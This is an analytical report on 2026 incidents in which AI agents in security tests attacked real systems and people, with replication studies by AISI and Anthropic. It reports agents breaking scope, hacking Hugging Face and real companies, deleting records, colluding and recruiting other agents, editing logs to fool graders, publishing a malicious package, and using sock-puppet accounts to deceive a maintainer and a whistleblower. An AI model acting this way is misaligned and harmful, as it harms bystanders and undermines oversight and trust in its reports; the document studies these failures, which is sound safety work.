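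On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. Early the next morning, the same agent found that a malicious dataset could make the company's server return unrelated data. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

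The attack wound down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the search had turned up little about the scorer. The investigators caution that AI agents, which were often unreliable, had to do much of the reading, and that the data missed a small part of the activity. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the course of events, which the investigators could follow in the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

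Some of the agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, but whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. This fits AISI's observation, reported in The Record, that the earlier cases of AI deception METR had documented were aimed at automated graders.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar incidents and reported three at the end of the month. In August it found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

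One of the four involved Mythos 5, the model that later targeted the maintainer in AISI's test. The fictional company it had to attack instructed new developers to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

The agent spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address for the account, so it looked for a phone number to register one, then tried to find money to pay for the number. Eventually it gave up on the phone number and found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

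After the agent published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

In the other three incidents, the models broke into systems directly. In four runs of one exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic says the model also deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real. In January 2026, an early version of Opus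 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In all four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination with other agents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google have since confirmed similar cases.

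### Which attacks needed someone to believe something false

One way to test AISI's claim is to go through each attack step by step and ask whether it could have worked without anyone believing something false.

| Step | Incident | Did a person have to believe something false? |
|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials and a malicious dataset | Hugging Face | No |
| Attacking a company's servers directly | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No |
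| Publishing a package that scanners installed | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No |
| Getting a maintainer to merge the pull request | AISI | Yes |
| Sending developers malicious files | AISI | Yes, to open them |
| Hiding instructions for coding assistants | AISI | Only if a developer had to start the assistant |
| Running code in GitHub's automated containers | AISI | No |

AISI's claim holds up well for the break-ins. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to persuade anyone there, and neither did Opus 4.7.

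The Record's broader wording fits the main AISI run but not the whole incident. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes a separate Mythos 5 run in which the agent placed malicious package information in repositories that GitHub's Dependabot service processes automatically. The code ran inside at least 53 of GitHub's containers without anyone approving it. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

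Even in the main run, the agent used persuasion only to get malicious code into the software. Gooding reports that the agent went through three versions of the malicious code behind its bug fix. It expected an automatic update inside the cyber range to install the software once the maintainer had merged and released it. If the maintainer had believed the agent but merged only the bug fix, the agent would have gained nothing it could use. Järviniemi and colleagues call the episode a supply-chain attack on real people, a description that covers both the malicious code and the deception.

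The PyPI case also blurs the line between deceiving people and breaking into machines. A developer who installs a package because the company's instructions list it is trusting whoever registered that name. The agent planned to exploit this trust, but the developers at its intended target were fictional. The attack instead hit a real scanner, which Anthropic believes treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Somebody had built that trust into the software in advance, so the agent could exploit it without speaking to anyone.

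The Hugging Face attack also involved a lot of persuasion, recognisable as social pressure, but all of it was between agents. Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' chances of passing. One recruiter argued that the other agent had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, so it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

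Gooding treats the attempted coordination between separate runs as another notable difference between the AISI case and the earlier ones. That was reasonable in early August, but three weeks later Wijk and colleagues described coordination at OpenAI on a far larger scale. The deception of people still distinguishes the AISI case. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the main run its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. "Clearest" implies a difference of degree, which fits the evidence better than a strict division into social and technical attacks.

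### The XZ Utils backdoor

Human attackers had already combined false identities with hidden code in XZ Utils, an open-source set of data compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the software engineer Russ Cox traces how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch in late 2021.

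The following spring, other accounts complained on the mailing list about the project's slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. Investigators generally think these accounts were sock puppets because they had almost no history elsewhere, but nobody has publicly established who ran them.

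Jia Tan kept contributing useful work and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 the account published a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor, which could have let whoever held the key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later while testing unrelated software, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux, but within a few more months it might have been on a very large number of servers.

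The July agent's plan was much like Jia Tan's, with an outwardly useful contribution and an apparently independent supporter. But Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust, while the agent had a new account and less than a day and a half. A maintainer has much less reason to trust a contributor like that, which probably helped the defenders.

Agents also make the attack easier to repeat. The XZ operation took someone years of work and targeted one project. Gooding warns that overstretched maintainers may struggle if agents try the same approach on many repositories at once. Most of those attempts could be as clumsy as the July one, and the attacker would still benefit if a few tired maintainers were fooled.

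The XZ attack also limits what could be new about the AISI case. Open-source maintainers had already faced invented supporters and concealed malware, but not from an AI agent that nobody had told to deceive anyone.

### What changes when the target is a person

A server usually responds immediately and gives the same answer to the same request. After one agent found the dataset flaw at Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the method, so hundreds could then build on the result. The attackers lost very little by making extra attempts.

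Maintainers remember earlier attempts to persuade them, and ten new accounts praising the same pull request would look more suspicious than one. Sending hundreds of agents to persuade a single person would therefore probably backfire. Spreading them over hundreds of projects avoids this problem, because each maintainer sees only one odd request and has nothing to compare it with.

Deception also takes longer to succeed. A stolen password works as soon as the server accepts it, but the July agent needed the maintainer to approve the code and then release a new version, without noticing anything wrong in between. A single objection at any point could undo the earlier persuasion, whereas an agent that has copied a database keeps the data even if the owner finds out an hour later.

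#### Repairing a flaw and repairing trust

Hugging Face's engineers could shut out the agents by cancelling the exposed credentials and correcting how their servers handled datasets. The same attack would then fail for anyone, however convincing their story. It is hard to find an equally effective fix when the weakness is a person's willingness to believe a stranger.

After the XZ discovery, Linux distributors quickly removed the malicious code by going back to older versions. That did not fix the situation that had let the code in, where an overworked volunteer had accepted help from someone who seemed capable and kind. A project can require a second maintainer to approve every change, but many projects have only one. It can also be stricter with newcomers, but nearly all of them are honest, and turning them away leaves a volunteer project with even fewer people to share the reviewing.

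Still, technical and social fixes overlap. Weak passwords, which gave Anthropic's models some of their access, come partly from people's habits, but a company can make its software reject short ones. A code-hosting site can enforce a second approval, so the rule doesn't depend on people choosing to follow it. These controls limit what a deceived person can do, though the second reviewer may believe the same false story.

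#### What each attack leaves behind

A break-in leaves records on the victim's machines, such as logins from unfamiliar places or large data transfers. These records help only if somebody checks them. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had attacked, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

The July agent did much of its work in public, where anyone could read its claims and the endorsement from its second account. But a sock puppet's endorsement can be worded exactly like a satisfied user's. Even a careful reader may find no contradiction, because a contributor can tell the truth about a bug fix and leave out what else the code does.

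In both the AISI case and the XZ case, people discovered the attack through its technical side. Demir, the student who raised the alarm, had spotted malicious instructions in a bug report. Tor traffic alerted AISI's own staff, and Freund began by investigating a slow login. However, the pressure on Collin had been visible on a public mailing list for almost two years, and nobody had raised an alarm about it.

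This suggests that an attack that used only persuasion would be harder to catch. If an agent talked a maintainer into giving it publishing rights and then did nothing for six months, defenders would find no malware or strange traffic, and the agent would look like a helpful new colleague. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have tried this, and a test lasting a day or two gives an agent little reason to wait that long.

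#### How the attacker responds to discovery

The package incident and the pull request can be compared closely because the same model was behind both. After its first malicious package had run on outside systems, Mythos 5 began preparing another in search of a new technical route to the flag, and was still working on it when the session timed out. On GitHub, where Demir's warning threatened the pull request, the agent also changed what it told people. Willison reproduces its claim that nothing in the request downloaded or ran anything. The Record reports that it also said the malicious content had been included by accident.

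Those two statements are inconsistent. If nothing in the request could download or run anything, there was no malicious content to include by accident. An attacker can discard code that fails and try something else, but readers can compare a false statement on a public page with the next one. The July agent made this comparison harder by editing its earlier posts and the history of its code.

The XZ attacker handled discovery in a similar way. In early March 2024, before Freund's investigation, testers at Red Hat, a Linux company, found errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that pointed them away from the real cause. A maintainer who explains and fixes a bug within days normally looks conscientious, so the response may have strengthened people's trust.

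The two Mythos 5 cases do not show that the model conceals its actions from people but not from machines, because the package agent had little occasion to explain itself. PyPI's automatic systems removed its package without requesting an explanation, and the scanners that installed it did not post warnings for the agent to answer. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing is reassuring about what they did unprompted. It is much weaker evidence of how they would have answered a suspicious person, because in the published accounts only the AISI agent had to face one while its attack was under way.

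## Whether the agent knew its targets were real, and whether other models do the same

Mythos 5 called the developers it targeted in July "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, its conduct was much less sinister. Security staff often rehearse scams on colleagues who play the victims, and nobody calls the trick emails lies. An agent that mistook the maintainer for one of these stand-ins would have made a serious error, but it would not have meant to deceive a real person.

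This charitable reading has some support. The network the agent was attacking really was simulated, and AISI had not told it to stay off the open internet. Compaction may have made the mistake harder to correct. The summary of the agent's work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, so the agent could resume work with a guess recorded as fact in its notes.

If the agent attacked only because it thought its targets were fictional characters, it should stop when it learns they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this prediction on the July run. Anthropic had already done similar experiments on the PyPI run, in which the same model published a malicious package. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rates the two incidents as comparably serious.

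### Adding evidence to the agent's notes

The AISI researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They compacted the transcript there, as the original test would have done. They then corrected the misleading words in the resulting summary, such as "personas" for "people", to get a neutral starting version.

They then applied up to 16 more edits, each giving the agent information it might have come across earlier. In one, they stated that a developer's account was much older than the exercise. In others, they stated that the agent had found the account only through a chance keyword match, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that an attack would have consequences for real people.

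The researchers let the model continue the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. The model had no internet access, and a simulator made up a realistic result for every command. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, and chose the edits at random for the levels in between. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

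After about four edits to its notes, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every continuation, even with all 16 edits.

Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as attacking, so a few of these runs might have stopped before anything reached the maintainer. This weakens the result only a little, because an agent whose notes describe the target as a real bystander has no good reason to keep preparing.

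The researchers then kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary. It repeated that the developers were real and out of scope, told the agent "DO NOT ATTACK", and instructed it to reverse what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations. Adding a direct order therefore worked most of the time, whereas the evidence in the 16 edits had not worked at all on its own.

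Both results are open to a fair objection: the edited summary still described the attack as under way and listed it among the next steps, so the agent's notes contradicted each other. AISI also acknowledges that an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary. Still, anyone who finds contradictory notes about whether to harm a stranger ought to check before going on, and the notes also suggested returning to targets that were in scope.

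Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, a later Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but nearly disappeared in the others.

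These models were also continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, using notes about its work. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how often they would start such an attack themselves than of whether they would stop one. Even the models that stopped usually didn't undo the earlier actions against the maintainer.

The charitable reading also fits poorly with the runs in which the agent didn't reason about harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking continuations contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model never raised a worry about harm that it could have dismissed by arguing that the maintainer was simulated.

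AISI suggests the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would fit Schulman's hypothesis about separate batches of training.

### Reasons that all pointed the same way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave detailed reasons for thinking otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument, across all the models, that did not support the conclusion. Some of those that Mythos 5 used were:

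| What Mythos 5 cited | Share of its answers | Why it is not evidence of a simulated maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| The project had a file for the AI assistant Claude Code | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| Machines on the range had looked up common sites such as GitHub | 86% | The lookups had no particular connection to this maintainer |
| The developer's page invited contributions | 49% | Many real developers do the same |
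| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| The project matched the theme of the exercise | 21% | The agent had found it by searching for that theme |
| The date was in 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

An agent that searches GitHub for words connected with its exercise will find projects that match the exercise, whether or not anyone planted them. It is easy to mistake that match for evidence that the projects were planted.

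All the invalid arguments concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers did not see Mythos 5 or any other model use a clearly bad argument to conclude that the maintainer was real. They took this as a sign of motivated reasoning, because confusion alone should produce errors in both directions, and these errors always made it seem acceptable to continue the attack.

This is good evidence, though weaker than it first appears. The maintainer was real, so most sound arguments would lead to that conclusion, and mistakes would tend to lead away from it. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't be the reason.

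The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 edits. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task, and the more invalid arguments it gave.

To check whether the agent's findings justified this growing confidence, they gave the results of its commands, without its reasoning, to another model, Opus 5. In 18 of the 25 continuations, Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It found no evidence either way in six and evidence for a connection in one.

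In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. This comparison is less useful because the investigation took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say what the right answer would have been.

### How Mythos 5 read its surroundings in the PyPI run

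Anthropic began with a simpler test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model the results of the agent's commands from the PyPI run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems.

In the original run, the agent clearly labelled its results as signs of the real internet for only 1% of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison with the fresh copies is slightly uneven, because Anthropic asked them directly, while the agent had to raise the matter itself. That difference could explain why the agent sometimes did not address the question, but not why it so often called real systems simulated.

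The answers Mythos 5 gave when Anthropic paused the run also changed over time. Soon after the model committed to its plan to publish the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, and it was still close to zero when the model published the package.

The agent was most willing to admit possible harm just after it chose its plan. If it had acted on an honest mistake, it should have been most confident then, and less confident as contrary evidence piled up. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the agent knowingly took a step that might be harmful.

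#### What it took to stop the agent

Anthropic then edited parts of the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added realistic signs of the live internet just before the agent committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which the agent said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one case, the agent acknowledged that it might be looking at the real package index and added that it was "proceeding regardless".

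A blunter message did work. In a line at the start of the agent's latest result, Anthropic told it that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The agent never went on to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is the best evidence for the charitable reading, because it suggests that the model would avoid a target once it had no doubt the target was real.

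Yet AISI's edits also included statements that the agent was on the live internet, and in that experiment it kept going. Where the statements appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's was in the most recent result, while AISI's were scattered through a long summary.

Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. The company inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the agent took after reading it.

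| Turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reasoning. If the effect is general, a limit that an operator states once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little influence by the end. Repeating the limit before risky actions would work better, but the operator would have to know which actions were risky.

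#### Whether the agent meant what it said

Anthropic also tried to find out whether the agent's answers were sincere. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that what the model admitted depended partly on who might be reading.

In other cases, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. At least one of two contradictory answers must misreport what the model believed, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

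Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the agent called the environment simulated in its reasoning, a description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. The company found no sign that the agent was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading.

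The experiments show that Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence in isolation, but that this recognition had little influence on what it did during a task. They can't establish whether it "knew" in the way a person would.

#### Permission as a separate question

An agent can recognize that a target is real and still attack it. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, identified the company as real in 89% of its answers and claimed permission to access the company's system in 75%. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old, the model carried on as before. When the system displayed a notice that outsiders had no permission, the share of continuations in which the model acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit note from the operator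 stopped these actions completely.

Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was authorised to do, and information about its authorisation largely corrected the mistake. Mythos 5 was less responsive to limits of this kind in the July test. XenoSpectrum reports that in ten of Mythos 5's runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the part of the network that the intended solution required. In seven of those runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack through that part anyway. The error left it with no permitted way to succeed, which makes the attempts easier to understand, but it could not have thought that the instructions allowed them.

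### A hundred simulated scenarios

The replications concern two runs by one model. To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI built a larger evaluation and first used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested the model before its public release, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation works.

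The researchers had a model write 100 detailed scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a list of systems in scope. The agent under test starts with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, and internet access appears to have been left open by accident. A second model, Opus 5, simulates the computers, the websites and any people the agent contacts, so nothing the agent does reaches a real system.

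AISI recorded how far each agent got, from researching an outside project, through building an attack and creating a false identity, to trying to influence a reviewer and deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran eight models through the scenarios and found these rates for the final stage:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
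| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The July attack was therefore not a one-off, and the problem is not limited to one company's models. But AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, by making the challenge look hopeless and the internet look open, so the 60% figure for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how often it would do this in ordinary use.

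For some models, the rates are probably underestimates even for these scenarios. Many Astra runs ended with the agent stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA. Opus 4.8 filled its context window with reasoning before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

#### Why some agents did not attack

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 decided against an attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they held back. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because a more capable model with the same priorities might overcome those obstacles.

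Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5 and then fell sharply. AISI thinks growing capability might partly explain the increases.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's failures. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of bounds in early tests and added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs that reached the final stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Any tester could easily add that sentence, but a failure rate of about 8% would still be far too high on a real network.

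In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer. The testing software sent its standard reply, which told the agent to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating that the message was probably automatic.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra behaved better by asking, until it accepted a form reply as an answer. Many companies also run agents unattended, with software that automatically tells them to continue. That software should probably refuse any request to go beyond the agent's instructions, or pause the run until a person can reply.

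### When the agent recognises the simulation

The tests were simulated, and agents' awareness of this may have inflated some of the rates. The problem is most serious for Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in under 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the July replications for this reason. Newer models recognising the simulation more often could also explain part of the increase across OpenAI's models, but Souly and colleagues say they can't determine how much.

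They still find Astra's behaviour concerning. Within a single run, it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as likely to be real. It often said it should treat the environment as real whatever its doubts, then attacked anyway.

Astra also sometimes claimed to have found errors in the simulation that did not exist. In one case, it decided that a file's fingerprint was fake because it was one character short, but the fingerprint had the correct 64 characters. This kind of mistake suggests that the model may have been looking for a reason to go ahead, much as Mythos 5 did, though the simulation also contained real errors.

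Souly and colleagues add that attacking an outside project violated the instructions whether or not the project was real. That is true, and it is a fault in a product that people rely on to follow instructions. But it is a less serious charge, because ignoring an instruction in a simulation does not by itself show a willingness to hurt anyone.

AISI's stronger argument for taking the results seriously comes from behaviour outside simulations. OpenAI has reported that a model stated or suspected that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. In July, Mythos 5 said the same about real people. If models sometimes describe real situations as simulated, an agent that attacks only "simulated" people could still attack real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said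 it is in a simulation.

How much this recommendation helps depends on the model. Mythos 5 rarely described its results as fabricated, and a real attack supports its score. Astra nearly always did so in the runs that produced its 32%, so that figure is a much less reliable guide to what it would do on the open internet.

### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Evaluation awareness could have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. This matters most for Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which scored almost perfectly in AISI's scenarios.

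AISI found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did this much more often. When the researchers asked the models afterwards what the exercise had been for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers, a much lower rate than the newer Anthropic models. Based on the July replications, the researchers think Opus 5.5's good behaviour may come partly from suspecting an alignment test, because models with that suspicion generally do not attack.

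Anthropic hypothesises that its newer models behaved better mainly because of additional alignment training, and those models also did best on a separate test of biased reasoning. AISI says only that it cannot rule out the alternative explanation. The two positions are therefore closer than XenoSpectrum implies when it presents them as a disagreement.

Both explanations could be partly right, and a model might have learned to spot tests as a side effect of the training that improved it. AISI's scenarios can't separate the two, because a model would score 0% whether it behaved well out of concern for the maintainer or because it suspected a test.

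The newer models look worse in Anthropic's own simulations. In one version of a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached the final stage only 1% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The two tests differ in what they count as harmful, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the 30% rate makes it hard to believe that training had removed the behaviour.

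In all of those harmful runs, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The runs therefore don't show whether the models would have held back on the real internet or persuaded themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that it was a simulation.

Anthropic's replays of its real incidents avoid part of this difficulty, because the earlier results in those transcripts came from real systems. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan, Mythos 5 itself declined to go ahead about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. In replays of another transcript, in which an internal research model was about to attack neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time.

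These replays are the best sign of a real improvement in Mythos 5.1, but each model chose only its next step, continuing a history that another model had created. Anthropic says the replays do not reliably measure how either newer model would behave over a whole run, and that designing tests that predict behaviour in real use remains an open research problem.

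## Whether the agent tracked what others suspected

Until Sinan Can Demir posted his warning, the July agent only had to look like an ordinary contributor. After that, anyone who opened the page could read that the code was malware, and the agent had to deal with the warning if it still wanted the maintainer's approval. Its replies are the best evidence of whether it was working out what these readers believed. It could have been doing so even if it thought they were characters in an exercise, just as a card player can bluff a computer opponent by keeping track of which cards the computer has seen.

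### What the agent said after the warning

AISI's diagram of the run, which Willison describes, shows the start of the exchange. The agent's first account replied to Demir: "Nothing in my PR [pull request] downloads or executes anything." According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent then planned to post from a second account a few minutes later, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account wrote that it had reviewed the code itself and saw no download or malware. The first account thanked it for "the independent verification".

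The agent also used the second account to pose as a myNetwork user who would find the update helpful, SC Media reports. It used the same false identity to write an email vouching for the change, according to Bot Mutiny, so the maintainers could have seen the same invented opinion in two places.

The agent abandoned its flat denial. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming in public that it had fixed an accidental mistake. According to SC Media, it also said the code was left over from private testing. XenoSpectrum gives the agent's explanation as an "honest mistake" and Digital Health Insights calls it an innocent one, so the exact wording is uncertain, but all four accounts agree on the substance. The agent now admitted that something had been wrong with the request, but it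 was asking the maintainer to approve a version that was still malicious.

AISI reports that the agent also considered adopting a new identity to continue. It was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token allowance and the run ended, so nobody knows whether it would have adopted one.

Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts replied to him.

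### A test for modelling suspicion

An agent models suspicion if its behaviour changes when observers' beliefs change but the facts do not. Psychologists use a similar idea to test young children. A child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave the room, then sees someone move the marble to a box. The child has to say where the doll will look when it comes back. A child who tracks the doll's belief will say the basket.

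In the July case, the code is the main thing to hold constant. Two copies of the agent could propose the same malicious change to two maintainers, one who has read only the title and one who has found the line that fetches a second program. If both copies send the same reassurance, neither is using what its maintainer knows. If one copy explains away the line and the other never mentions it, they are probably using what their maintainers know.

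The real run allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Before the warning, the agent only said the change was ready to merge. After the warning, with the code still the same, it issued a denial and brought in a second account. Read literally, this shift in behaviour passes the test.

A public warning also makes approval less likely, so the agent might have issued its denial simply as another attempt to get approval. A bare denial is therefore weak evidence that the agent tracked what others suspected.

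The delay between the two posts is much harder to explain as a retry. Waiting a few minutes did not change the code. It was useful only if a reader comparing the times might otherwise conclude that one person was behind both accounts, which is the purpose stated in the agent's summarised reasoning. The thanks that followed served the same purpose, because thanking someone for an independent review implies that the reviewer is a different person.

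AISI's diagram summarises the agent's reasoning about the delay, and a summary can make a purpose look neater than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought comes from the model under investigation, which makes it hard to verify. Here, though, the agent's public behaviour matches the plan. The second account posted its review, and the first account treated that review as a stranger's.

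The excuse about private testing is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent tracked what others suspected. The agent's story had changed, but so had the code, and a contributor who replaces part of a pull request has to explain the change whether or not readers are suspicious. The excuse would be stronger evidence if it covered only what Demir had already exposed.

The agent's thought of taking a new identity is ambiguous evidence that it tracked suspicion. An account whose owner has been caught with malware loses its value because people no longer trust it, and the agent apparently recognised this. But it would have had much the same reason to switch if it merely expected GitHub to block the account, as GitHub did to another account in the July incident.

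### Why the second account had to look independent

A hypothetical example shows how much the agent stood to gain from a believable second account. Suppose a reviewer thinks a pull request is 50% likely to contain malware. Out of 200 such requests, 100 would be malicious and 100 clean. Suppose also that an outside programmer who inspects them calls 90 of the clean requests clean, but also 30 of the malicious ones. A clean verdict is then three times as likely for clean code as for malicious code, and it should lower the reviewer's estimate from 50% to 25%.

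The programmer passes 120 requests, 30 of them malicious, so the chance that a passed request contains malware falls to 25%. If a second, equally skilled programmer inspects the same code without consulting the first and also passes it, 9 malicious requests and 81 clean ones remain, so the chance falls to 10%.

An attacker with a second account would use it to endorse the code whether the code was clean or malicious, so that endorsement shouldn't change the estimated chance that the code is malware.

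| What the reviewer has to go on | Malicious requests left | Clean requests left | Chance of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One independent clean verdict | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Two independent clean verdicts | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| An endorsement from the author's second account | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The figures are invented, but the last row applies quite directly to the July case. The agent's denial gave a careful reader almost no evidence of innocence, because guilty and innocent contributors both deny such accusations. A comment from a second account was equally weak evidence if readers recognised who had written it, but it could have halved their suspicion if they took it for an independent review.

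Even partial doubt weakens the endorsement. If the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that it comes from the author, and that this chance is the same for clean and malicious requests, the endorsement lowers the estimated chance of malware only to about 41%. So an attacker benefits from anything that makes the two accounts look less connected, and loses most of that benefit when readers begin to suspect a connection. The delay could not make the code look any better, but it made sense as an attempt to make the praise look as if it came from somebody else.

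A reviewer who discovers that the account is a sock puppet should still give its verdict no weight, but should become more suspicious of the author, because honest contributors rarely invent supporters.

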